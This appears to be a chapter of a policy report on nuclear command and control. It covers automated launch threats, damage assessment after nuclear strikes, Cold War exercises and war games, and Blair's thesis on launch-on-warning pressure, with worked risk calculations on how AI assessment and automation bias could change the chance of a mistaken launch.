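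### Testing automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy that did not know about it. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz asked what would happen if a government announced such a system and used it for blackmail. A threat to start a nuclear war with a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer does not take that into account unless someone programs it to. Giving it the decision can therefore make the threat more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he cannot swerve by throwing out the steering wheel.

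They tested the idea with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, artificial intelligence will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and US intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

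The first survey, of 800 British adults in September 2023, gave each person one of these versions. People who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. They were over 13 percentage points more likely to expect Russia to use a nuclear weapon by mistake. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the automated threat did not make people significantly more alarmed about Russia or more supportive of military spending.

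That survey used strong wording, telling people that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the softer wording to 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom considered both versions. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier draft of the research, also reports how the members responded to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons.

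| Members of Parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary one, and the small difference in accident risk was not significant. But support for crossing Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, or roughly ten people in a group of 117. On the seven-point scale, making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it.

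Strangely, the members gave in more often to the threat that involved a computer, though they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Another possibility is that backing down from an unprecedented threat would be easier to explain to voters. The surveys did not test either explanation.

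The scenario also removes the hardest part of making such a threat. People in the survey learned from trusted intelligence agencies that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that a state is very unlikely to share its source code, and that states have a reason to bluff if automation gives an advantage. They describe the effects as "meaningful but modest". They still think a threat could work as long as the target saw a reasonable chance that it was true.

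The results do not show that Perimeter would have deterred an attack better than an ordinary force. The Estonia scenario concerns nuclear first use in response to a conventional attack, where the difficulty is making the threat credible. Perimeter was meant to retaliate for a nuclear strike, and a threat to do that is credible even without such a system.

Few scholars want any government to automate a launch. The best-known exceptions are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in a 2019 article that the United States needs its own Dead Hand because new missiles leave too little time to respond. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* doubts that governments could automate a launch safely. An enemy could feed the system misleading data, and developers would lack data from real attacks to train it on. The lack of training data matters less for a system like Perimeter,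 which followed fixed rules, but an enemy could feed misleading data to either kind of system.

Schwartz and Horowitz favor a treaty against automated launch but concede that verifying it might be impossible. They put more weight on making forces able to survive a first strike, so that a government afraid of decapitation has less reason to automate. According to a summary of a discussion in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the United States does not need an automated chain of command but Russia does. One likely reason is that the United States keeps more of its warheads on submarines at sea, which can wait for a successor to give the order.

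## After the first detonations: assessing damage and deciding whether to continue

After a nuclear attack, the surviving leader, whether the president or a successor, would have to judge what the weapons had hit, who had fired them, which forces and leaders were left, and whether the attacker meant to stop there. Without those judgments, the leader could not sensibly choose between stopping, waiting and striking again.

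No one has faced this stage. The only nuclear attacks, in 1945, hit a country that had no nuclear weapons. The evidence therefore comes from exercises, models and inferences from how the equipment works.

### Finding out what was hit

The best evidence of an attack's scale and purpose may be the warning system's predictions of where the missiles would land. Ashton Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, thought these predictions might be the only clear indication a president ever got, because he expected such information to be hard to obtain once the warheads had landed.

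Other sensors could show where warheads had exploded. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon planned to put detectors for visible light, X-rays and electromagnetic pulse on its GPS navigation satellites. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a double-peaked flash whose shape depends on the weapon's power. The flash reaches each satellite at a different time, so comparing the arrival times shows where the explosion was to within a fraction of a kilometer. The detectors could also confirm that American warheads had reached their targets.

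These sensors could also help a president make an earlier decision about whether to launch the silo missiles. Warheads from submarines would explode 10 to 20 minutes before the more accurate land-based missiles reached the American silos. Detecting those explosions would rule out a false alarm unless the sensors had also failed.

Even if commanders knew where a warhead exploded, they would need reports from the bases to learn what it destroyed, and a silent base might have lost only its communications. Suppose an attack destroys half the bases. If 10% of the surviving bases cannot communicate, a silent base has a 91% chance of having been destroyed. If 60% of the surviving bases cannot communicate, that chance falls to about 63%, only slightly above the 50% estimate before anyone tried to call.

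A surviving base could still lose communications. One explosion a few hundred kilometers up could send an electromagnetic pulse across the whole United States and damage electronics, though nobody can predict how much damage it would do. Explosions also disturb the upper atmosphere, which then absorbs the high-frequency radio signals used for long-distance voice calls. Absorption falls with the square of the frequency, so it is a hundredth as great for a satellite link at ten times the frequency. But satellites can fail without regular signals from ground stations, and an attacker would probably target those stations.

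A leader could also ask the enemy. In 1985 the hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype link, and all its terminals were in prime target areas. Officials had repeatedly rejected a voice or video line for fear that leaders would react emotionally or misunderstand each other. Ashton Carter suggested that the two countries agree beforehand to use high-frequency radio, which would work again once the atmosphere recovered. In a 2024 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Paul Bracken pointed out that strategists want rivals to be able to communicate their red lines, but militaries see communications as a prime target.

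### Command posts in the air

The United States has relied heavily on aircraft as command posts that can survive an attack, because an enemy cannot easily target a plane in flight. From 1961 until at least 1985, Strategic Air Command always kept one plane in the air with a general aboard. The Air Force also kept modified Boeing 747s ready to carry the president or a successor. These planes could send launch orders over the horizon through trailing antennas several miles long.

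The 747s were vulnerable on the runway, since a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive within ten minutes and the crew needed several minutes to take off. In the air, they could still encounter dust, radioactive clouds and electromagnetic pulse, and they had to refuel or land. Ashton Carter noted that a president who depended on the plane's antennas could not wait long to decide. Silo generators and batteries would also run down after the power lines went dead.

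The submarines could survive for months, but the aircraft that relayed their orders could stay up for only a fraction of that time. Unless other radio links survived, leaders would have to send any orders while the aircraft could still relay them. This weakens the argument that submarines let a country take its time.

### Succession in practice

The law sets the order of succession if a president dies, but surviving officials would still have to find the successor, establish that everyone higher in the order was dead or unable to serve, and brief the successor on the war. An injured president could cause more confusion than a dead one. Knight-Boyle recounts that after Reagan was shot in 1981, he was separated from the military aide who carried the strike options.

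In March 1982 the Reagan administration ran two linked exercises, Ivy League and Nine Lives. In the scenario, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, a surprise attack on Washington killed the president, played by former Secretary of State William Rogers. Officials then tested a plan to send potential successors to secret locations. Six months later, Reagan approved a directive that included this plan.

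In *DDI Participation in NINE LIVES IV and IVY LEAGUE 82 Exercises* (1982), Gates, the CIA's analysis chief, collected frank critiques from the agency's participants. One senior official complained that staff had "inundated" the president with information that did not deserve his attention in such a crisis. Intelligence reports listed facts without interpretation. So many messages went to the military commanders that those marked routine or priority never arrived. Participants also passed 9% of the exercise's classified information over telephone lines that an enemy could have tapped.

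The successor in the Nine Lives exercise was Richard Schweiker, the health secretary. He had served on the armed services committees of both houses of Congress but had trouble understanding the briefing on the nuclear war plan. At one point, when the two sides had just exchanged massive missile attacks and their bombers were three hours from their targets, the command post was mainly discussing how to reconstitute Congress. A CIA officer called it "daunting" for some 30 people to manage a world war and a devastated country.

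These people were rested and safe, and knew their families were too. President Eisenhower had warned his cabinet not to assume that leaders would handle the aftermath "with calmness", according to Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*.

The government may also have prepared for the death of everyone in the legal line of succession. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Had Secret Succession List, Network Says* relayed a 1991 CNN report of a Reagan-era plan to choose a president from outside that line. The candidates reportedly included Richard Helms, a former CIA director who had played the vice president in the Ivy League exercise. Such a plan might keep the government running, but officers could reasonably doubt an order from someone the Constitution did not put in charge.

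### Ball's case against controlled nuclear war

Some US strategists hoped to fight a nuclear war in stages, with each side limiting its strikes and watching how the other responded. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, argued in *Can nuclear war be controlled?* (1981) that the command system would break down too early for this to work.

Ball argues, in Lin's (1983) condensation, that all-out retaliation needs only enough surviving weapons and one order that gets through, while a controlled war needs sensors, planners and two-way communications to keep working together for weeks. Any further equipment is insurance for all-out retaliation, but a new capability gives less insurance in a controlled war because planners write options that depend on it.

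Ball estimated that the Soviet Union could push the American system below what a coordinated, measured response would need by using 2% of its warheads, or 140 from a force of 7,000. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, which published Ball's paper, had reached a similar view a year earlier. *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, a newspaper report, quotes the institute's conclusion that leaders would probably lack the information for full control after 50 to 100 detonations. The two estimates may share data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

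Leaders would also come under political pressure, as the public might demand revenge or an immediate end to the war. Officers might quietly obstruct orders they opposed. Leaders would feel pressure to use weapons while they still could, because they would fear losing contact with their forces.

Ball concluded that American leaders would in practice be able to choose only large-scale retaliation or no response. That seems too strong, because he did not claim that one or a few explosions would wreck the system, or that the forces could not receive an order to retaliate. If the system can survive a few explosions, a president could answer a small strike with another small strike. Ball's argument works better against a long series of exchanges.

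### The case for limited options

The main reply came from President Jimmy Carter's White House. In July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which called for prepared limited strikes, staff who could write new plans from the latest intelligence, a reserve of the weapons most likely to survive, and stronger command links. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), planners wanted a "look-shoot-look" capability to find a target, strike it, assess the damage and decide again.

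Brzezinski argued that preparing only for "all out spasm war" made such a war more likely. Colonel Odom, who drafted much of the directive, expected a slow conflict because leaders would realize how vulnerable they were and how few weapons they had left, and would not waste them. He predicted that "days and weeks will pass as we try to locate worthy targets".

This reply is a strong one, because a president with no limited options might have to choose between surrender and mass killing. A durable command system would also help under any strategy. But Odom's slow war needs leaders who can still see what is happening and talk to their forces, and Ball doubted they could. Defense Secretary Brown, who helped produce the directive, did not expect a nuclear war to stay limited. Odom later wrote that the government did "little or nothing of consequence" to carry out the doctrine.

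Ashton Carter illustrated the difficulty with a chain of eight steps. Soviet forces carry out a limited attack as ordered, American sensors assess it correctly, American leaders understand its purpose, their reply reaches the forces, and the forces carry it out. Soviet sensors then assess the reply correctly, Soviet leaders understand it, and their order to stand down gets through. He arbitrarily assumed each step had a 10% chance of failing, which leaves a 43% chance that all eight succeed. The table extends the calculation to other error rates and to a plan that needs two such rounds.

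| Chance of error at each step | One round goes as planned | Two rounds go as planned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |

The calculation shows how quickly small errors add up, but not how likely a limited war is to become an all-out one. Some errors would be harmless, and a lost message might even end the fighting. But errors would probably be more common in the second round, after the first had damaged the equipment.

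### Proud Prophet

The best-known test of these ideas is Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon war game that began in June 1983 and involved several hundred people. Jones (2026), a historian at the US Army War College, pieced together the public information about the game in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published in War Room. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the American decisions, while stand-ins hid their involvement from the other players.

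The game started with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet forces then invaded and used chemical weapons. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear artillery. The Soviet team responded in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe, and went on to strike military targets in attacks that also damaged cities. Finally, Weinberger ordered a general nuclear attack. Bracken, who chronicled the game, wrote that half a billion people died in the initial exchanges and that at least as many were likely to die later of radiation and starvation.

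Weinberger's side had followed existing NATO doctrine, which assumed that a limited strike would persuade the Soviet Union to accept a ceasefire. The teams explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. According to the official report, signals that one side thought "simple and clear" were hard for the other to understand. Escalation in this game therefore did not depend on the communications link failing.

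The evidence comes from a single game and has serious gaps. The Pentagon deleted much of the report before releasing it, including the findings, so most of the public account comes from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game. Americans played the Soviet side, using Soviet plans as US experts understood them, so the conclusion that Soviet leaders would not have accepted a ceasefire partly reflects what those experts believed.

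Lawyers, Guns & Money's *nuclear war games* (2024) reports that in a more recent series of war games on a US-China conflict, 3 of 15 games ended in general nuclear war and diplomacy mattered more than nuclear threats. The games were not a fair sample of real wars, because the designers wanted to find out what makes nuclear use more likely. Even with a fair sample of 15, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wars ending in general nuclear war would be about 4% to 48%.

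### One strike or a large exchange

A leader would face different problems after one limited strike than during a large exchange.

| Question | After one limited strike | During a large exchange |
|---|---|---|
| What was hit? | Sensors and links mostly work, and survivors can report | Many bases are silent, and sensors may be damaged |
| Who did it? | Possibly unclear, if no satellite detected a missile | Usually clear |
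| Was it meant to be limited? | The central question, and sensors cannot settle it | Hard to tell, because even strikes on military targets damage cities |
| Who decides? | Probably the president, with advisers | Possibly a successor, with a small staff |
| Can the two sides talk? | Yes, though they may not trust each other | Perhaps not |

After a single strike, the main risk is that leaders misinterpret accurate information, as the teams in Proud Prophet did. A small attack could be the enemy's entire plan, or it could be meant to blind radars before a larger attack, as Russian officers feared in 1995. The president would probably have hours to think, unless more missiles were on the way.

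Ball's argument applies mainly to the large exchange. Ashton Carter made a similar distinction, noting that the United States would most want to limit its response when the attack itself was limited and had therefore done less damage to the command system. But a limited war can become a large exchange within an hour, and leaders may not notice when their information becomes unreliable.

### Ending the war

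Ending a war requires someone on the other side who has the power to agree. Weinberger wanted the United States to be able to end a major war on favorable terms even after nuclear use, but American plans also targeted the Soviet leadership. When the press reported Presidential Directive 59, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left "to turn off the war".

Presidents had asked for plans that could spare certain targets, such as capital cities, at least at first. According to the National Security Archive, military planners had dropped that option by 1982, though the briefing prepared for Reagan still listed it. A strike that a president intended to leave Soviet leaders alive to negotiate might therefore have killed them.

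An order to stop also has to reach more units than an order to fire. Suppose 20 units each have a 90% chance of receiving a message, and 15 are more than enough for retaliation. An order to fire has about a 99% chance of reaching at least 15 of them, but an order to stop has only a 12% chance of reaching all 20. American procedures reduce this problem, because crews need an order to fire and bombers that hear nothing turn back. The danger comes from units that have received a launch order but not yet carried it out, and from any system like Perimeter in which silence could lead to a launch.

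### AI damage assessment and replanning

General Cotton of Strategic Command said the command network has to let the forces "know when to stop" as well as when to shoot. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help assess damage and route messages through whatever links survive an attack. Software could also have helped with the worst problems of the 1982 exercises by sorting the flood of messages and explaining the war plan to a confused successor.

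Routing messages is the easiest of these uses to defend, because engineers can test it by cutting links and the receiver can check whether a message is authentic. Damage assessment is harder to defend. An AI system could combine missile tracks, detonation data and reports from bases to estimate which forces were left, but developers would have only simulations to train it on, as with attack assessment. Ball noted that the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests also prevents full-scale tests of electromagnetic pulse.

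The equipment may not survive either. A model that runs in a distant data center would be useless once the links failed, so the aircraft would have to carry it. Durkalec and colleagues point out that war uses up and destroys advanced tools, and that leaders' trust in the remaining tools will depend on how those tools performed earlier. An assessment system that worked well after the first strike could lose half its sensors in the second and keep producing high-confidence estimates from old data. Its users would need to see which readings had arrived since the latest explosions and which figures were guesses.

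Tired, frightened people would have trouble noticing the difference. The CIA team in Nine Lives already tended to respond to incoming cables instead of thinking ahead. In a real war, a 30-person staff might have no other source to check the software against.

Faster replanning could also remove the time in which leaders might arrange a ceasefire. Strategists have long wanted to reassign surviving missiles to the most important remaining targets, and AI could do that in minutes. Odom's hope for a controlled war depended on days or weeks passing between strikes while planners looked for targets. Software that found targets immediately would remove that pause. Faster damage assessment could have the opposite effect by showing that an attack was smaller than leaders feared.

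Designers could build a system that estimated damage and showed how long each surviving force could wait, but proposed new targets only if a leader asked. A successor who learned that the submarines were safe and could still receive orders for another week would have less reason to fire that night.

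## Do the earlier judgments decide the outcome?

From the first alert to the last damage report, leaders depend on what other people and machines tell them. Some analysts conclude that these earlier judgments, more than the leader's order, settle whether a warning ends in a launch. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A leader cannot check the sensors and knows only what officers and software report.
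2. When missiles seem to be on the way, the leader has minutes to decide.
3. Planners, commanders and crews have prepared for years to launch within those minutes, and they expect an order.
4. A leader in that position will usually accept the assessment and pick one of the prepared strikes.
5. The judgments made before the leader joins the call therefore largely settle the outcome, so automating them matters more than who gives the order.

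Hardly anyone disputes that leaders depend on reports or that they have little time to decide. People disagree about how strongly the system pressures leaders to launch and whether a leader would give in.

### Blair's thesis

The fullest version of the argument is in Blair (1993), *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, which is about how the US and Soviet command systems could produce a nuclear war that neither government intended. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), a survey of the debate by Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, sets out the reasoning.

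Blair started with command systems rather than weapons. Both countries had spent billions on submarines and other forces that could survive an attack, but the headquarters, warning centers and radio links needed to direct those forces were much easier to destroy. A country might have hundreds of missiles left after an attack but be unable to use them as planned.

American planners wanted to be sure of hitting a long list of Soviet targets, while Soviet planners wanted to keep strict central control of their weapons. Neither could count on achieving its goal after a large attack, and firing before the enemy's warheads landed seemed to solve both problems. Launch on warning therefore became, in Blair's words, "the primary mode of command system operation" in both countries, regardless of official policy.

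Crews were then trained and equipped to launch quickly. Blair recalled practicing launch on warning "a hundred times" as a Minuteman officer from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Security Archive. By the late Cold War, American crews could reportedly launch about 90% of the Minuteman force within three minutes of a valid order, and some estimates put the Soviet figure at up to 80%.

On this account, a war could start without any leader wanting one. A false warning sets off checklists at every level, and each person who completes one makes the warning look more credible to the next. By the time the president joins, refusing to attack means overruling the whole organization. Blair later compared the president to "a conductor on a runaway train" and described the response to a warning as the "rote enactment of a prepared script". He concluded in *Mad Fiction* (2014) that it would take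 "far more presidential will to withhold an attack than to authorize it".

Blair also thought that planners had narrowed presidents' choices long before any crisis. They had assigned many warheads to targets in the immediate suburbs of Soviet cities, so a strike meant to spare the cities would not really have spared them. In his newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), he added that both militaries held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, contrary to the popular belief that only the presidents did. He urged the two countries to become more than "cogs in the nuclear machinery".

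But as Ford points out, Blair's book says that the system's structure and procedures created pressure to launch, while the decision itself remained with political leaders. Blair also thought that launch on warning probably did not suit the Politburo, which was used to deciding collectively. Jeffrey Lewis's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) sums up the more cautious version of the argument, that the limits of the command system bias it toward launch on warning "in fact, if not policy".

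Some of Blair's claims about the Soviet side are less certain. In 2014 he wrote that both sides had come to doubt their ability to retaliate so strongly that they preferred to strike first. The National Security Archive, which stresses how few Soviet documents are available, reports that by the early 1970s Soviet defense officials thought a first strike unpromising because US forces were too dispersed. Podvig's view that Soviet and Russian procedure is to wait for actual detonations also conflicts with Blair's account.

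### Bracken and Sagan

Bracken and Sagan also traced the danger more to how the system works than to what leaders want. Bracken studied how two countries' alert systems can raise each other's alert levels, while Sagan studied accidents inside one country's system.

Sagan drew on Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are inevitable in certain organizations, however careful their staff. In these organizations, parts interact in unexpected ways, and each step follows the last so quickly that there is no slack for improvising. According to Ford, Sagan thought the US nuclear system still had some slack during the Cuban missile crisis. The system then lost much of that slack as the military added better sensors, computers and the ability to launch on warning.

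Other researchers believe organizations such as aircraft carriers can run dangerous operations safely if they have backups, train their staff and give them freedom to respond locally. Sagan doubted this would work for nuclear command. Backups add complexity and can hide faults or fail together, and training in routine procedures may not help in an unexpected situation. Secrecy and fear of blame also make it harder to learn from mistakes.

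Sagan's theory explains where a false warning might come from, and Blair's explains why someone might act on it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support Sagan's theory more than Blair's, because the errors were of the kind Sagan's predicts, but officers caught them within minutes.

Earlier judgments settled those cases by ending them safely before they reached a president, so the cases cannot show what a president would have done. In 2018 Blair wrote that officers had notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times since those cases, because there were more missile launches to track. No president responded with a nuclear launch, but these warnings probably involved a few missiles from countries such as North Korea, which is a much weaker test than an apparent attack by Russia.

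### Leaders can wait

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested, offers the simplest objection to Blair, which is that a president "always has the option not to employ nuclear weapons" and can keep gathering information or choose another response.

Official policy has long allowed for this. President Reagan's 1981 guidance was that the United States should not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but should leave Soviet planners unsure of what it would do. Ford argues that critics and officials often talk past each other because critics describe a capability and officials describe a policy. Herman Kahn, a leading Cold War strategist, suspected that plans for very fast reactions were mostly for show and that "the buttons are not really connected".

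Whether waiting was sensible depends on what would have survived a Soviet first strike. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the United States could still retaliate massively afterward, though perhaps less coherently. If so, presidents did not need to launch early to deter an attack.

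Blair's defenders can reply that planners judged a retaliation by whether it would hit the targets on the list. A disorganized retaliation might miss many of them and still be enough to deter an enemy. A president and a briefer could therefore disagree about whether waiting was acceptable, and the briefer would be the one describing the consequences. The Nautilus Institute reports a long-standing worry that, in an extreme crisis, military authorities would tell the president that launching under attack was necessary.

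A president is free to wait, but how useful that freedom is depends on knowing that waiting is safe. Chambers and colleagues recommend training the president's advisers, making forces and communications harder to destroy, and structuring the conference so that it doesn't pressure the president to decide. They would still keep the ability to launch promptly, because in some circumstances holding back could leave the country worse off. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) proposal called "decide under attack" would give the president the option of a delayed response. Its author thought that a president would surely consider the political situation when judging whether a warning was real.

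### First use starts at the top

The argument also assumes that the chain begins with a warning. Blair himself described the danger that a false alarm could push a president into retaliating, and the opposite danger that a president could push the military into a first strike without good cause. Only the first fits the claim that earlier judgments settle the outcome. If a president decides to attack a country that has not launched anything, the most important judgment is the president's, and limits on warning software would not restrain it.

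This gap matters because an unexpected war may be the less likely route to nuclear use. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers nuclear use much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin a conflict. A leader already fighting a conventional war can ask for a second opinion and hear from people outside the warning system.

Such a leader still depends on reports, and Shanahan warns that there may be no time in a crisis to ask how AI has shaped them. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. It is evidence that a fast targeting process can let an error lead to an attack, but not that software caused the error.

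Leaders can also influence the judgments that reach them. A president who wants to strike can keep asking for evidence of a threat until someone supplies it. The early judgments would then shape the decision, but the president would already have influenced them.

### Leaders created the deadline

A leader who has only minutes to decide faces a deadline that earlier leaders chose to accept. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, at one point rejected launch on warning. The National Security Archive recounts a meeting at which General Bernard Schriever cited launch on warning to justify a proposed warning satellite. McNamara reportedly replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In August 1962 he ruled against deploying the satellites, partly because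 hardened silos had made early warning less important.

Harold Brown, by contrast, believed that the possibility of launch on warning would make an attack on the silos less attractive to the Soviet Union, and as defense secretary he supported adding the option to the war plan. He initially favored using only land-based missiles, but Strategic Air Command persuaded him that the plan's goals also required bombers and submarines. In 1979 Odom advised canceling the option because the warning systems were not good enough and the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos", but the administration kept it.

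Civilian leaders therefore had more control over the posture than the image of a runaway train suggests. But some of the record supports Blair. After a briefing on likely American deaths, Kennedy concluded that a preemptive attack was "not possible for us", yet planners kept a preemptive option in the war plan. As a candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, but neither he nor Obama changed the basic posture. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

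Brown's approval is hard to separate from the military's influence over it. In peacetime, a president could remove much of the time pressure, but would have to overcome an organization with strong reasons to keep its options. Once a warning arrives, it is too late to change the posture.

### One false alarm in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows what the argument gets right. Suppose that officers wrongly accept 1% of serious false alarms as real attacks. In half of those cases the leader has to decide whether to launch, and orders a launch 20% of the time. The forces carry out 95% of those orders. Multiplying the four figures gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that a serious false alarm ends in a launch.

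Now suppose AI halves the share of false alarms that officers wrongly accept. Suppose its success also makes leaders trust it more, so a leader who is told that an attack is under way orders a launch half the time.

| Step | Without AI | With AI that leaders trust more | Most the risk could grow if only this step got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers accept the false alarm as real | 1% | 0.5% | 100 times |
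| It reaches the leader as a launch decision | 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| The leader orders a launch | 20% | 50% | 5 times |
| The forces carry out the order | 95% | 95% | 1.05 times |
| Launch after a false alarm | About 1 in 1,050 | About 1 in 840 | |

The AI makes assessment twice as good but raises the risk of a mistaken launch by a quarter. The benefit disappears once the leader's chance of ordering a launch reaches 40%. This is the danger of automation bias, and testing only the assessment software would show an improvement.

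The result depends on how much better the software is. If it cut wrongly accepted alarms to a fifth instead of a half, and leaders trusted it just as much, the overall risk would fall by half. A large enough improvement would lower the risk however much leaders trusted the software, because a false alarm that officers reject cannot cause a launch. If officers accepted fewer than 0.095% of false alarms, the risk would be lower than before even if every accepted one led to a launch. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 3,150 realistic false alarms with none accepted.

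Halving any of the four figures in this calculation halves the risk, whether the figure describes the officers or the launch crews, so no stage matters more because of its position. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim that early judgments matter most.

The last column supports a better version of the claim that the earlier judgments matter most. Officers who now reject 99% of false alarms could become much worse at it, while crews who already carry out 95% of launch orders could hardly add to the risk. If the early stages work as well as the Cold War alarms suggest, careless changes to them could do the most harm. The leader's decision comes next, and it could also improve. If better communications and more secure forces let leaders wait, and they ordered a launch in 2% of cases instead of 20%, the risk would fall tenfold with no change to the warning system.

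The four figures are also linked, and an analyst who estimates each one separately before multiplying them will miss this. A crisis can make officers more likely to believe a false alarm and report it up the chain of command, and make leaders more willing to act on it.

Suppose one false alarm in ten happens during a crisis.

| Step | Calm period | Crisis | Average over all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
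| Officers accept the false alarm as real | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| It reaches the leader as a launch decision | 45% | 95% | 50% |
| The leader orders a launch | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| The forces carry out the order | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Launch after a false alarm | About 1 in 3,100 | About 1 in 31 | About 1 in 280 |

The averages for each step are the same as in the first example, but the overall risk is almost four times as high. More than 90% of it comes from the few alarms that happen in a crisis, so testing each stage in ordinary conditions would miss most of the danger. Blair's *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability* similarly criticizes safety standards for rare disasters because they had covered only peacetime nuclear operations and not an advanced crisis.

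### Safeguards at every stage

People who want safeguards throughout the chain reason in much the same way as in the example. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose adopting the event trees that engineers use to assess nuclear reactors. An event tree starts with a fault, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and branches at each safeguard. A backup system might correct the data, or operators might check it against the original source. Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives the risk from that fault, and adding the risks from all such faults gives the total.

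Saltini and Pan want governments to set a ceiling for this total and suggest, as an example, a chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. With one serious false alarm a year, the first invented chain would carry a risk about 9,500 times that ceiling. Governments could choose how to stay below it. Saltini and Pan compare this to a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which leaves the choice of device to the skydiver. They think a promise to keep a human in the loop may offer only an "illusion of safety" because it doesn't establish how likely an accident is.

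The proposal would force governments to look for the kind of trade-off in the first table, but the risk is hard to quantify. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their method has trouble with human and organizational behavior, which makes up most of this chain. They argue that trying would still be worthwhile, because finding that nobody can calculate the risk would show how little the existing promises guarantee. Shanahan is more doubtful about modeling. He thinks no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he wants leaders to take a precautionary approach. He also wants officials to trace AI's influence through conventional systems as well, and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

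Lin accepts much of this but would judge each use of AI separately. He applies tests like those of the Federation of American Scientists workshop, and also asks whether mistakes would have minor consequences and whether the rest of the system could work without the AI. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets these standards much better than judging within minutes whether an attack is real.

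### AI in warning as a net gain

Others, including Agahi, emphasize the false alarms that better warning could prevent. The calculation supports this view, since a large enough improvement in assessment lowers the risk no matter how much leaders trust the system. In that case, limiting AI in warning could let through false alarms that the software would have caught. Still, Agahi concludes that whether AI helps depends on its reliability and on safeguards that keep it in a supporting role.

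Lin offers the November 1979 alarm as a counterexample. He argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for a real one, because realistic exercise data include everything that sensors would detect. But while a system that received only NORAD's processed data would probably have made that mistake, one that also received data directly from the sensors could have noticed that the two conflicted, as the officers did.

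Lin also thinks the risk of using AI in warning systems depends on the forces those systems serve. The same software error is much less dangerous if a country has no silo missiles it might feel pressed to launch. Ford would instead reduce that pressure with missile defenses and a command system that can survive an attack, so that presidents have a credible option of waiting. He expects this to cut the risk of accidents without weakening deterrence. Stronger communications are easier to justify than missile defenses, because an adversary might respond to defenses by building more missiles.

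### Human choices as the main danger

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, argues in AI Frontiers that the debate about AI and launch decisions is a distraction. He thinks political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgment to let a machine make their most important decision or to follow its advice against their own views. He says AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war because it encourages arms races, adds to misperception and guides weapons that leave less time to respond.

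Singer is probably right that few leaders would give up the decision. But a leader who would never take orders from a machine could still believe its report that missiles were on the way. A reader commenting on the article similarly asks whether a leader with access to an extremely capable AI adviser would really not consult it, even as one adviser among many. Singer also worries about misperception, which depends on what leaders are told, so his position is closer to the argument about early judgments than it first appears.

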